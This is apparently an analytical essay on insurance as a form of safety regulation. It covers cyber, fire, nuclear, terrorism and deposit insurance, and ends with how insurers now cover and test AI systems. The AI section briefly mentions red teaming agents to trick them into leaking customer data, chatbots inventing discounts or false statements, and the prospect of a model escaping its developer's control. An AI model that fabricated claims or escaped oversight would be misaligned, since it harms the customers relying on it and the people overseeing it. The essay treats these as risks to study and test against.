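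Insurers have relied heavily on application forms. A typical form covers the applicant's revenue, the number of personal records it holds, its encryption, backups and staff training, and how quickly it installs software updates. An underwriter may question a large customer in more detail. Some insurers also scan an applicant's systems from the internet for known weaknesses, but they learn little from this about what an intruder could do once inside.

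For years, customers' answers about their security were only loosely connected to the price of cyber insurance. For *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019), Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues read documents that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Some insurers had so little data of their own that they borrowed rates from competitors or from other kinds of insurance. The simplest pricing formulas ignored the customer's security.

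Forms are also a poor way to find out how secure a company is. Many questions allow only a yes or a no, but a company may have a safeguard on most of its computers and not on the most important one. The person who fills in the form may not know the answer, and has an incentive to give the one that makes the policy cheaper. The answers also describe the company on a single day, while staff, software and attackers' methods keep changing.

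Multi-factor authentication asks a user for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. Suppose it cuts a company's yearly chance of a claim from 4% to 2% if the company uses it everywhere. Suppose also that only half of the applicants who say they have it use it everywhere, and the others get no benefit. The companies that answered yes then have an average risk of 3%, so the safeguard appears to cut claims by a quarter when full use halves them.

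An insurer with 500 such customers would expect 13 or 14 claims a year from the 450 that said yes and 2 from the 50 that said no. It could collect those figures for years without learning whether the answers help predict claims. Insurers would learn faster if they pooled their records, as fire insurers did, but they would still need to know which of the yes answers were true.

Insurers sometimes discover only after an attack whether a company had the security measures it reported. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The company had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, but after criminals attacked it, Travelers alleged that it had used this only for its firewall. The company agreed to the cancellation. Travelers avoided the claim, but its check came too late to prevent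 the attack. The case may have made other applicants more honest, though a company that had filled in the form in good faith might reasonably doubt that its insurer would pay a claim.

Trout notes that critics of regulation by insurance accuse insurers of encouraging box-checking exercises. A form with no inspection behind it invites exactly that.

### The safeguards insurers insisted on

Insurers became much more demanding around 2020 and 2021, when ransomware claims rose sharply. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a company's files and demand money to release them. Many insurers began to refuse cover or offer much less of it unless the customer used multi-factor authentication for remote access. They also wanted backups that an intruder could not reach from the main network, and software that detects suspicious activity on individual computers.

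Requiring these safeguards was the best thing cyber insurers had done for security, and it looks a lot like Atkinson's sprinkler rule of 1880. The safeguards already existed, and most customers could afford them. They also reduced the insurer's costs, since a company with good backups can restore its files without paying a ransom. A security manager who had spent years asking for money for these safeguards could now tell the board that the company would lose its insurance without them.

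The number of attacks the rules prevented is uncertain. Companies were reading about ransomware in the news and had their own reasons to act. Insurers also improved their results by dropping customers with weak security and lowering policy limits, neither of which makes computers safer. A refusal of coverage could take an old fuel tank in Michigan out of use, but a company can usually keep running an insecure network without cyber insurance.

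### Lawyers and the missing report

A company that discovers a computer break-in often calls a lawyer from a list that its insurer has approved, and the lawyer hires the technical investigators. This is supposed to put the investigators' findings under legal privilege, which lets a client keep certain communications with its lawyer out of court. It doesn't always work. In 2020 an American court ordered the bank Capital One to give an investigator's report on its data breach to the customers who were suing it.

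A careful lawyer may decide that it is safest to have no written report after a computer break-in. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2022), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than sixty people involved in responding to break-ins. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to put recommendations in writing and limited who in the company could see the findings. This is the practice behind Trout's cyber example. It also deprives insurers of information about how attackers got in, which they need to write better questions for their forms.

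An insurer can still save money by going without the report. Suppose customers are suing an insured company for $10 million after a break-in. A frank written report would raise their chance of winning from 20% to 50%, which would cost the insurer $3 million on average. The report would also help the company reduce the yearly chance of another break-in from 10% to 5%. A second break-in would do $20 million of harm, of which the insurer would pay $4 million. On average, the report would therefore prevent $1 million of harm a year but save the insurer only $200,000. The insurer would need fifteen years to recover its $3 million, and the company might switch insurers after one.

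The $3 million is not a saving for society, because the customers have already suffered the harm and the lawsuit only decides who bears it. Preventing the next break-in would reduce the harm. A liability insurer profits from both legal work and prevention, and will prefer whichever is cheaper.

This may explain why the same industry could insist on backups and discourage written reports. Restoring a company's systems costs the insurer the same whatever a court thinks of the company's conduct, so the insurer can save that money only by preventing or limiting the damage. Boiler and fire insurers mostly covered damage to their customers' own property, which legal defence could not reduce either. Nuclear liability insurers are somewhere in between, since their engineers work on both safety and legal defence.

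### Where insurers succeeded

In the more successful cases, the insurer could observe the precautions that mattered. Insurers can easily check a tank's age and material, a device in a car records harsh braking, and an inspector can see whether a mill has sprinklers. A director's honesty and the security of a large computer network are much harder to check.

Insurers can afford to inspect large customers closely. If an engineer's visit costs $10,000, that is about 1% of the average premium for a site with one reactor, but several times what a petrol station pays in a year. Michigan's insurers still improved thousands of small stations, because they could set a sensible price from a few facts about the tank without inspecting much themselves.

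The case for specialist insurers and mutuals is strongest when somebody has to spend money on research or inspection before anyone can save money, as with the factory mutuals' lanterns and the Swiss monopolies' fire prevention. Michigan's insurers were commercial companies competing for business, but they did not need a mutual's advantages because safer tanks already existed and the law required every owner to buy cover.

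Clear liability helps because it leaves less to argue about in court. Trout thinks insurance works best as regulation when the law makes one party pay without proof of fault, or makes that party the only one victims can claim from. If the victims of a break-in did not have to prove negligence, a frank report on its causes would do less damage in a lawsuit. The "no-fault" car insurance that many American states adopted in the 1970s did nearly the opposite. Injured people claimed from their own insurers and had less right to sue the driver who hit them, so careless drivers owed less. Cohen and Dehejia estimate that limiting liability in this way raised road deaths by about 6%.

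Most of the statistical evidence concerns frequent accidents. Michigan had more than six leaks a year for every 100 sites, so a change of a fifth was easy to detect. Suppose insurance halved the yearly chance of a disaster at each of 100 chemical plants from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Over thirty years, the insured plants would have an average of 1.5 disasters in total, compared with 3 at 100 uninsured plants, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

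## Whether insurers stay alert when no losses come

Insurers of rare disasters see as few accidents as the researchers who study those disasters. An insurer's reason to inspect depends on how much it has promised to pay and how likely it thinks an accident is. A long run without claims does not reduce the promised payment, but it can lower the insurer's estimate of the likelihood and so weaken its reason to inspect.

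The chemical plant discussed earlier has a $500 million policy. At a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, a $200,000 inspection that halves the risk reduces the insurer's expected claims by $250,000 a year. If the insurer concludes after ten years without a loss that the risk was always 1 in 4,000, it expects the inspection to save only $62,500 and cancels it, even though it still has $500 million at stake.

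### What a clean record can show

A plant with a yearly accident risk of 1 in 1,000 has a 97% chance of going thirty years without an accident. A plant that is twice as dangerous has a 94% chance. Suppose an owner starts out thinking his plant is equally likely to be either kind. After thirty years without an accident, he should raise the chance that it is the safer kind only from 50% to 51%, though he may feel more confident than that.

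An insurance pool that covers 100 such plants, all of the same kind, can learn much more. The chance of no accident at any of them in thirty years is:

- 0.999^3000, or about 5%, if the yearly risk at each plant is 1 in 1,000
- 0.998^3000, or about 0.25%, if it is 2 in 1,000

The clean record is twenty times more likely if the pool insures the safer plants, so a pool that began with even odds should now be 95% sure that it does. Such a record would still be lucky, since even the safer plants would have three accidents on average.

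This works only if the risk stays the same. Suppose the plants are ageing and the pool wants to know whether the risk has doubled in the past five years. Those years provide only 500 plant-years of experience. The chance of no accident in that time is 61% if the risk has not changed and 37% if it has doubled, so five years without an accident should reassure the pool only slightly.

The plants also have to fail independently. If they all use the same control software and one rare fault would wreck every plant at once, the pool learns no more about the risk of that fault from the records of a hundred plants than from the record of one. If the fault occurred, the pool would face a hundred claims together.

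Even a long record without accidents can't show why the plants were safe. If the pool's inspections had halved the risk, the pool might conclude from the lack of accidents that the inspections were no longer needed and stop them, which would double the risk.

Loss ratios, or claims as a share of premiums, have similar limits. Trout treats ratios above 90% as a sign of underpricing or unexpectedly high claims, and ratios below 40% as a possible sign of overpricing. These thresholds make sense for common losses, but for a single plant with a 1 in 1,000 risk, the ratio will be zero in almost every year, whatever the insurer charges. Nuclear insurers' steady profits are therefore weak evidence that they have priced a meltdown correctly.

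A low loss ratio can also mean that another insurer paid. Trout argues that American cyber insurers had priced in catastrophes by 2017, because their loss ratio that year was only 32.4% even though the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused about $3 billion of insured losses. But the drug company Merck alone claimed about $1.4 billion for NotPetya under its property policies, so much of the loss fell outside cyber insurance.

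### How quiet years loosen a market

A soft market is a period when insurers compete hard, prices fall and conditions of cover loosen. It usually follows profitable years, when insurers with few claims build up more capital than they can use at current prices and the profits attract newcomers. Some insurers cut premiums or drop awkward conditions to win customers, and the others have to follow or lose business. Then a large loss destroys capital, some insurers leave, and prices jump. Economists have suggested several causes of this underwriting cycle, including the time it takes to rebuild capital after a large loss and the habit of setting prices from past claims.

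High interest rates also give insurers more room to cut prices. Insurers invest premiums until they have to pay claims, so when rates are high they can make money even if their claims and expenses exceed their premiums.

Insurance prices rose sharply after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In a letter that Insurance Journal (2001) published that November, Warren Buffett, whose company Berkshire Hathaway owns several large insurers, predicted that a flood of new capital, much of it from unsophisticated investors, would end strong pricing within a year. Cyber insurance premiums also rose steeply after the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 and, according to Trout, have since returned to their earlier levels.

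Competition is especially risky when accidents are rare, because the most optimistic insurer tends to win the customer. An insurer that judges the chemical plant correctly and inspects it has to charge at least $450,000 a year for the $500 million policy. A rival that believes the risk is 1 in 4,000 expects $125,000 a year in claims without any inspection, so it charges that and wins the customer. Its true expected claims are $500,000 a year, so it loses $375,000 a year on average. But it has a 99% chance of going ten years without an accident, in which case it collects $1.25 million and pays no claims, while the underwriter who priced the policy correctly has to justify losing the customer.

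The evidence that prices fall after good years is much better than the evidence that insurers inspect less. Premiums are easy to track, while a shorter visit from an engineer may leave no public record. The German case shows that competition can lead insurers to cut fire prevention, but it doesn't show the effect of a soft market, because prices to small customers were rising.

### Terrorism at no extra charge

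Before September 2001, American businesses usually got terrorism cover free with their ordinary commercial insurance. This was silent cover, which means the policy neither named nor excluded the risk. In *Terrorism Insurance*, testimony from the audit office of Congress, Hillman (2004) explained that insurers had considered the risk so low that they did not identify it or price it separately. He put their losses from the attacks at about $40 billion. Trout gives $32.5 billion, which made the attacks the costliest event for insurers up to that time.

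Trout is too generous to insurers when he concludes that they completely failed to foresee an attack like September 11 and counts it as an "unknown unknown", a risk that nobody had considered. He himself reports that earlier terrorist attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars without much reaction from American insurers. Buffett also admitted that he had seen the danger and done nothing. "Predicting rain doesn't count; building arks does," he wrote, according to Insurance Journal's *Berkshire Earnings Hit by Sept. 11th* (2002).

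Berkshire had estimated its loss at about $2.3 billion before tax, including about $1.7 billion at its reinsurance subsidiary, General Re. Buffett said an insurer should accept only risks that it can evaluate and expects to profit from, limit what a single event or several related ones could cost it, and avoid dishonest customers. General Re had broken all three rules in the previous three years, even though it was a specialist with billions of dollars at stake and an owner who understood the danger.

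Better underwriting would probably not have prevented the attacks, since the insurer of an office tower has little influence over airport security. But it could have kept insurers from promising more than they could pay. Buffett thought a nuclear attack on New York could have caused $1 trillion or more of insured damage, far more than the capital of all the world's insurers.

### Who had modelled a pandemic

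Business interruption insurance replaces some of the profit that a company loses when it has to stop work, typically after a fire or flood. When governments closed businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic, many owners claimed on it. Trout reports that insurers took heavy losses because they had not foreseen long lockdowns and because their policies were unclear. Many believed that they had excluded pandemics, until courts ruled against them. (American courts mostly sided with the insurers.)

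Life insurers did much better. They had not faced a pandemic as deadly since 1918, but they had used records of old epidemics and models of how diseases spread to estimate how many customers might die in a new one. The European Union's solvency rules, which set how much capital insurers must hold, also require life insurers to allow for a pandemic. Trout says COVID-19 did not surprise them and they came through it fairly well. They were also lucky that it mostly killed old people, who tend to have less life insurance.

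This comparison is the best evidence that an insurer can stay alert to something that hasn't happened for generations. But life insurers had an easier job. They pay for deaths from nearly any cause, so anyone who asks what could kill many customers at once will soon think of a pandemic. An insurer covering a restaurant's lost profits had to imagine a virus, a government order to close, and a judge who read the policy differently from its lawyers. Cyber insurers would have had to imagine millions of employees working from home on poorly protected computers. Trout attributes the jump in cyber claims in 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, though it was probably not the only cause.

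Trout concludes that insurers competently price risks they know about, even when the odds are very uncertain, and fail badly with risks they haven't considered. Pandemics fit this pattern well, but terrorism doesn't. The distinction is also much easier to apply after a disaster, because when an insurer charges nothing for a risk, an outsider can't easily tell whether it overlooked the risk or considered and dismissed it.

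He adds that governments, markets and other businesses did no better at foreseeing these events. That is a fair defence of insurers, but it weakens the case for relying on them, because having their own money at stake was supposed to make them look harder than others.

### Ten years of free deposit insurance

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US government agency, repays insured depositors when a bank fails. Banks pay into the fund it uses, and government examiners inspect and rate the banks. But Congress controls how much the FDIC can charge, and in 1996 Congress decided that most banks didn't have to pay.

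Under the 1996 law, the FDIC could not charge well-capitalized, highly rated banks as long as its fund held at least 1.25% of insured deposits. *Deposit Insurance*, a chapter of the FDIC's history of the 2008 crisis, confirms that at least 90% of banks paid nothing at any given time in the ten years after the law. *Bank and Thrift Deposit Insurance Premiums*, which covers the period up to 2004, also found that most paid essentially no premiums.

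Deposits kept growing, so the fund fell from 1.33% of insured deposits at the end of 1996 to 1.21% at the end of 2006. The free cover also removed an incentive to limit risk, because a bank that took more risk paid nothing for it unless its capital or its rating fell far enough.

No banks failed in 2005 or 2006. Congress let the FDIC charge every bank again from 2007, but it also gave credits to banks that had helped rebuild the fund in the 1990s, and these offset their new premiums. The fund had hardly grown when the crisis arrived:

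| Year | Bank failures | Fund at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 0 | 1.21% of insured deposits |
| 2007 | 3 | 1.22% of insured deposits |
| 2008 | 25 | Falling, with $24 billion set aside for expected failures |
| 2009 | 140 | $20.9 billion below zero, with $44 billion set aside |
| 2010 | 157 | Still below zero |

The FDIC never ran out of cash, partly because much of the shortfall was money it expected to owe but had not yet paid. But it had to collect more from banks when they could least afford it. It charged them an extra $5.5 billion in the second quarter of 2009, when they lost a combined $3.7 billion. In December it collected another $45.7 billion by making them pay about three years of premiums in advance.

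Steady premiums would have kept the fund above zero only if they had built it well above its 1996 level of 1.33% of insured deposits. In March 2008 it held $52.8 billion, or 1.19%. At 1.33% it would have held about $6 billion more, far too little to cover the later shortfall. At 2% it would have held about $36 billion more, which would have been enough. The FDIC reached a similar answer by simulating the years from 1950 to 2010. It found that moderate, steady premiums would have kept the fund positive through both banking crises in that period, but only if the fund had held more than 2% of insured deposits before each one began.

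The FDIC has used 2% as its long-term target since then. Mitchell and Kleinpaste (2026), in *Is the FDIC's 2% Designated Reserve Ratio still the right target?*, object that the simulation counted the losses the FDIC expected during the crisis, which were much larger than its actual losses. They write for the American Bankers Association, whose members pay the premiums, but their objection is reasonable if the aim is to have enough money to repay depositors. If the aim is to keep the published balance above zero in a panic, the simulation was right to count expected losses, because those pushed the balance below zero in 2009.

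The fund has now passed its legal minimum of 1.35%, and in June 2026 the FDIC proposed lower premiums, according to the Kansas City Fed. Hill (2026) reports in *FDIC Calls For Narrower Resolution Plans, Assessment Cuts* that the cuts would save banks $4 billion a year, about a third of what they pay. The Times Leader editorial *Americans rely on deposit insurance. Now is the time to fortify it* argues that banks are making record profits and can easily afford to keep paying until the fund reaches 2%. The proposal is much milder than the free cover of 1996, since banks would still pay something, but it follows the same reasoning that a fund with plenty of money can charge less.

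### After the shock

Insurers can go from ignoring a risk to refusing to cover it. After September 2001, reinsurers began to exclude terrorism as their contracts came up for renewal. Insurers did not want to carry the whole risk, so they excluded it too. By February 2002 most states had adopted standard wording for these exclusions, according to GAO's earlier testimony, *Terrorism Insurance*. Trout reports that the price of each dollar of cover for O'Hare Airport in Chicago rose more than 275-fold. The danger to the airport had surely not grown that much in a few months, so most of the increase must have come from insurers' alarm and shortage of capital.

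An exclusion protects the insurer, but it also removes the insurer's reason to monitor the risk. A company that no longer covers terrorism has nothing to gain from checking whether a building has barriers against truck bombs. Exclusions also take effect slowly because most policies run for a year. After the attacks, Berkshire was therefore still carrying large terrorism risks that nobody had paid it to take.

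Congress brought terrorism cover back in 2002 by promising to share the losses and making insurers offer it. Two years later, Hillman found that the industry had made no progress towards a reliable way of pricing terrorism risk. He also found that most businesses were not buying the cover less than three years after the costliest insured disaster in history, perhaps because they thought an attack on them was unlikely.

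Insurers reacted better to the ransomware losses of 2020 and 2021 than to the September 11 attacks, because they knew which safeguards to demand against ransomware. Nobody knew of similar safeguards for an office tower threatened by a hijacked aeroplane.

### What keeps attention steady

Laws that require cover or inspection, such as those for boilers and reactors, have the longest record of success. The weak demand for terrorism cover in 2004 suggests that customers may not buy cover when they are free to decline it.

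Legal requirements have limits, though. Deposit insurance stayed in force throughout the years of free cover, and examiners kept rating the banks. The FDIC later found that the ratings it had used to set large banks' premiums often did not reflect their worsening condition quickly enough. Governments can also loosen inspection rules. *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a rule, effective November 2026, that narrows the problems examiners can formally tell a bank's board to correct. The rule is meant to focus examiners on serious financial risks, but they might let small problems grow instead.

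The FDIC's simulation supports collecting premiums through good years, although a simulation can't show how banks would have behaved. Refunds can help or hurt, depending on when they arrive. Nuclear operators wait ten years for theirs, and large claims in the meantime reduce the amount. By contrast, the 2006 deposit insurance law required the FDIC to return half of any money in its fund above 1.35% of insured deposits and all of it above 1.5%. Banks would have received these refunds after a few quiet years, however risky their lending had become, but the fund never grew large enough. No study seems to have measured whether the nuclear refunds prevent accidents.

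Solvency rules make an insurer calculate every year what a disaster would cost it, even if nobody there expects one. Life insurers' experience with COVID-19 is decent evidence that the rules help, but they help only with disasters that someone has thought to include. They may also miss the rarest ones. Trout notes that insurers often plan for the worst loss they would expect once in 100 or 250 years. If an insurer covers a single plant with a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of an accident, that loss is zero, so the test would not make it set aside anything for the plant. An insurer with a hundred such plants would have to plan for at least one accident.

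Reinsurers could in principle make an insurer keep inspecting, since they bear part of the loss and deal with many companies, but their record on terrorism is not encouraging. Before the attacks, reinsurers, like insurers, covered terrorism at no extra charge because they had gone years without large losses from it. After the attacks, reinsurers were the first to withdraw the cover.

Specialist staff have kept boiler and nuclear inspections going for decades. An engineer whose only job is inspecting boilers has a personal reason to insist that they are still dangerous, and the training to find out whether they are. But General Re also employed specialists, and they broke basic rules for three years, so expertise is not enough if managers want more business. Hartford's inspectors brought in revenue, which probably protected them more than their expertise did.

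Reports of near misses give an insurer data to study when there are no accidents. Suppose that each year 1 in 20 chemical plants has a dangerous rise in pressure that its operators stop in time, and that bad maintenance would double this to 1 in 10. Over five years, a pool of 100 plants would expect 25 such events with good maintenance and 50 with bad, a difference it would almost certainly notice. If bad maintenance also doubled the annual risk of an accident from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the pool would expect 0.5 accidents over the same period with good maintenance and 1 with bad, so it could learn very little from counting accidents.

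A count of near misses is useful only if they have the same causes as accidents and plants report them honestly. A plant that expects each report to raise its premium will probably report fewer. Hartford Steam Boiler avoided this problem by sending its own inspectors, who could see every working day that boilers were still dangerous.

There is little direct evidence that near misses keep insurers careful, and terrorism is a clear case where they did not. Insurers knew from attacks before 2001 that terrorists could cause hundreds of millions of dollars of damage, but still included terrorism cover at no extra charge.

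## What insurers cover and check at AI companies now

Most insurers now cover AI risk without naming it in their policies or charging for it, as they did with terrorism before September 2001. The insurance broker Aon estimates that this "silent" cover accounts for more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry. Some insurers are preparing to exclude AI risk, and a few sell policies written for it.

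Insurers that cover AI risks have two groups of customers. The first is the many thousands of firms that use AI, such as banks with customer-service chatbots. Most of their likely losses are small enough for an ordinary insurer to cover. The second is the handful of companies that build frontier models, each of which might need billions of dollars of cover.

### One flooded kitchen, three policies

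Suppose a shop's chatbot gives a customer the wrong instructions for installing a dishwasher. The kitchen floods, and the customer claims $40,000 from the shop.

If the shop has an ordinary general liability policy that doesn't mention AI, the insurer pays, because the policy covers damage to other people's property. Covering a risk that the policy doesn't mention is called silent cover. The insurer probably never asked whether the shop had a chatbot, and it learns nothing about chatbot risk from the loss unless its claims staff record that a chatbot wrote the instructions.

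At the next renewal, the insurer might attach a standard exclusion, CG 40 47, which removes coverage for injury, damage and advertising claims that arise from generative AI. The shop would then have to pay for the kitchen. A narrower form, CG 40 48, excludes only advertising and personal injury claims, such as defamation, so the insurer would still pay for the kitchen, as AI Central's *The coverage gap* explains. The shop could try to recover its money from the company that built the model, but probably wouldn't get much. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, according to CSIS, and other developers have similar terms.

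The shop could also buy a policy written for AI. Hartford Steam Boiler began selling one to small and medium businesses in March 2026. One of its example claims is for water damage caused by a chatbot's installation guide. But Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* warns that some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. Under such a policy, a shop that had switched to a newer model might get nothing. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out almost any chatbot.

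The wording also affects who has a reason to check the chatbot. An insurer with silent cover would benefit from better instructions but may not know that the chatbot exists. An insurer that has excluded AI has no reason to check. One that sells AI cover knows about the risk and has to pay for covered losses.

### How far insurers have withdrawn

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), the Verisk business that also grades fire departments, made its generative AI exclusions available from January 2026. Bloomberg Law cites a review of state filings that found 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions that year and that state regulators had approved over 80% of requests by April.

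These numbers make the withdrawal look bigger than it is. A national insurer has to file in each state, so about fifty insurers could account for all 2,369 filings. A filing also gives an insurer only the option to exclude AI. AIG, for example, told regulators it had no plans to use its exclusion. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited and says customers should worry more about older exclusions, such as those for professional services or data loss, which insurers could apply to AI claims.

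Some of the new wording is very broad, though. W.R. Berkley proposed excluding claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If the owner of the flooded kitchen alleged that a chatbot had written the instructions, the shop could lose its cover even if an employee had written them.

Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it will advise clients to go elsewhere if they do, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. This pressure may preserve cover for Marsh's clients, but it may also keep that cover silent, leaving insurers with a risk they have not examined.

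### Where the 90% figure comes from

The 90% figure became widely known in July 2026, when *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) used it to argue that insurers have not priced the risk from AI agents. Agents are AI systems that can carry out tasks, such as moving money or changing software, with little human oversight. The paper is mostly a review of existing research and a plan for the insurance industry. It took the figure from Aon and did not measure silent cover itself.

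The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, led the study and would gain if more businesses bought AI cover. According to Fortune (2025), its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early Anthropic employee, and another founder, Rajiv Dattani, was chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Four of the study's 37 authors work for AIUC, one for Anthropic and one for OpenAI. Most of the rest come from insurers, brokers, universities and research groups. The lead author, Cristian Trout, is the only one responsible for every claim.

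Some people in the industry think the warnings are overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). Dattani replied that businesses can't adopt AI until they know somebody has quantified and managed the risk, which may be true but doesn't answer the objection.

In a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, respondents said they collect little information about customers' use of AI. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re concluded in 2026 that general liability insurers do not model or price AI risks. Silent cover is therefore probably very common, but there is too little information to know whether the share is 90% or, say, 70%.

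AIUC's analysis of public data found that AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, because its index of incidents roughly doubled each year while its index of use grew by about 350% a year. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions, and they think the worst losses are getting larger. Air Canada lost C$812 over a discount that its chatbot had invented, whereas the solar company Wolf River Electric is suing Google for at least $110 million over false statements in AI search results. If the average incident became more than five times as expensive, insurers would pay more per unit of use despite the 80% fall.

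### What insurers sell instead

Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. Other specialist policies usually have limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines. QBE will cover fines under the European Union's AI Act, but only for customers who can show that they follow the Act's governance rules. Startups such as Armilla, Testudo and AIUC also sell AI cover.

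The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance think tank, found that more than 90% of the corporate insurance buyers it surveyed wanted cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Survey answers may overstate what firms would actually pay. Demand was also strongest among firms with high exposure or severe past failures, so an insurer that can't tell good AI systems from bad ones may attract the riskiest customers.

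Developers need much more cover than these products offer. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in October 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times as much, to settle one copyright case, and is paying from its own funds. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of Testudo, said the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in saying it is scarce, but Aon also says the industry doesn't yet have enough capacity for frontier developers.

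The National Law Review reports that Anthropic warned investors, in the registration statement for its share offering, that any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Companies use these statements to warn of almost anything that could go wrong, so this is not a forecast. The mention of expertise is still striking, because an insurer without it could not inspect a developer properly, however much money it had.

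OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up captive insurers, which could help them set money aside but would not bring in an independent inspector. The shortage of cover at least limits moral hazard, since a developer with $300 million of insurance would have to pay most of a $10 billion liability itself.

### How an underwriter tests an AI system

Underwriters usually start by asking companies questions. Trout and colleagues want them to ask whether a system only recommends actions or also carries them out, how much a person oversees it, who manages its risks, and whether the company can undo a bad update. Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* adds that insurers are watching whether agents have more access to a company's systems than they need. Beazley already asks about AI governance before it will sell a policy.

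Many other underwriters seem to know too little. Nearly half of those surveyed at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one in five businesses had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different companies, and underwriters may have picked better customers, but the gap is large.

For specialist policies, insurers often also rely on tests. In a performance evaluation, testers give the system ordinary tasks and count its mistakes. In red teaming, they attack the system to find out how bad a failure could be, for example by trying to trick it into releasing customer data. If several agents work together, testers can corrupt one and see whether the others spread the error.

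Trout and colleagues suggest using the results to set a price:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the average cost of a failure, probability is the chance of a failure per use, and exposure is the number of uses. The next three terms adjust for the system's design and safeguards, the customer's industry, and the risk that many customers will claim at once.

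Suppose a bank's agent handles 1 million conversations a year, and 1 in 100,000 leads to a $20,000 claim. Expected claims are $200,000 a year. Say the underwriter multiplies this by 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 because the customer is a bank and 1.1 for accumulation, then allows for a 10% profit margin. The premium is about $293,000.

That price is only as accurate as the estimate of 1 in 100,000. If testers run 1,000 conversations without a failure, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000, which would mean $60 million of claims a year. They would need about 300,000 conversations without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. Testers can simulate that many, but simulated customers may not ask the strange questions that real ones do.

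### AIUC-1 and its rivals

A recognised standard saves each underwriter from inventing its own tests, as the UL mark did for electrical equipment. Trout and colleagues compare four that an insurer could use. One of them is AIUC's own, AIUC-1, a conflict of interest that they disclose. The comparison includes how each standard deals with hallucinations, the false statements that AI systems sometimes make up:

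| Standard | Publisher | What it requires on hallucinations | Minimum test scores | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | International Organization for Standardization | Nothing specific | No | Probably every five years |
| AI Risk Management Framework | US National Institute of Standards and Technology | Nothing, but it recommends safeguards | No | Every few years |
| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance | A general check for invalid outputs | No | Not known |
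| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Specific safeguards and tests by a third party | Yes, with tests every quarter | Every quarter |

AIUC-1 looks the most useful of the four to an underwriter, because it produces test results as well as a certificate. It isn't yet clear whether certified systems lead to fewer claims, since the standard dates only from 2025 and there don't seem to be any published claims figures.

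AIUC also sells insurance, so like FM, it might have to pay if it certified a faulty product. The amount would depend on its share of each claim.

### When the model changes

A bank can replace the model behind its AI agent in an afternoon, so an inspection of the agent can go out of date much faster than an inspection of a boiler. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold during a one-year policy, and the customer might give the agent much more important work.

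Quarterly tests are much better than a yearly questionnaire, though they can still miss a change for up to three months. An insurer that covers only a named model protects itself if that model is unexpectedly replaced, but leaves the customer uninsured. Trout and colleagues would prefer that auditors give customers time to fix faults, and that insurers raise premiums or refuse renewal for those who don't.

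They also want developers to send insurers data on which model a customer uses, whether its safety filters are on and what its agents do. This would work much like the device that recorded drivers' braking. For now it is mostly a proposal, and a customer may not want its insurer to know that much about its business.

### Nobody is paid to look for the worst case

Red teaming can reveal the worst that one company's agent might do, such as sending the bank's money to a criminal, but it is not designed to show whether the underlying model could escape its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon. AIUC-1 is for businesses that deploy agents and has no controls for the companies that supply the models.

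Insurers may soon have even less reason to examine those models. Three developers supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use, so one fault could cause claims from thousands of customers at once. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude losses caused by faults in the underlying model. The bank's insurer would then gain nothing from finding such a fault. The developer's insurers would still have a reason to look, but they would have at most a few hundred million dollars at stake.

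Insurers also have trouble getting useful evidence. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re argues that standard tests of AI models, which measure accuracy on fixed sets of questions, are poorly suited to underwriting, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*.

CyberCube's *AI Catastrophe Risk* sorts possible AI disasters into six families so that insurers can work out which policies would have to pay. That could help an insurer limit its losses, but it would not make a disaster less likely. Trout and colleagues still recommend that risk-modelling firms "begin" to model AI catastrophes, which suggests this work is at an early stage.

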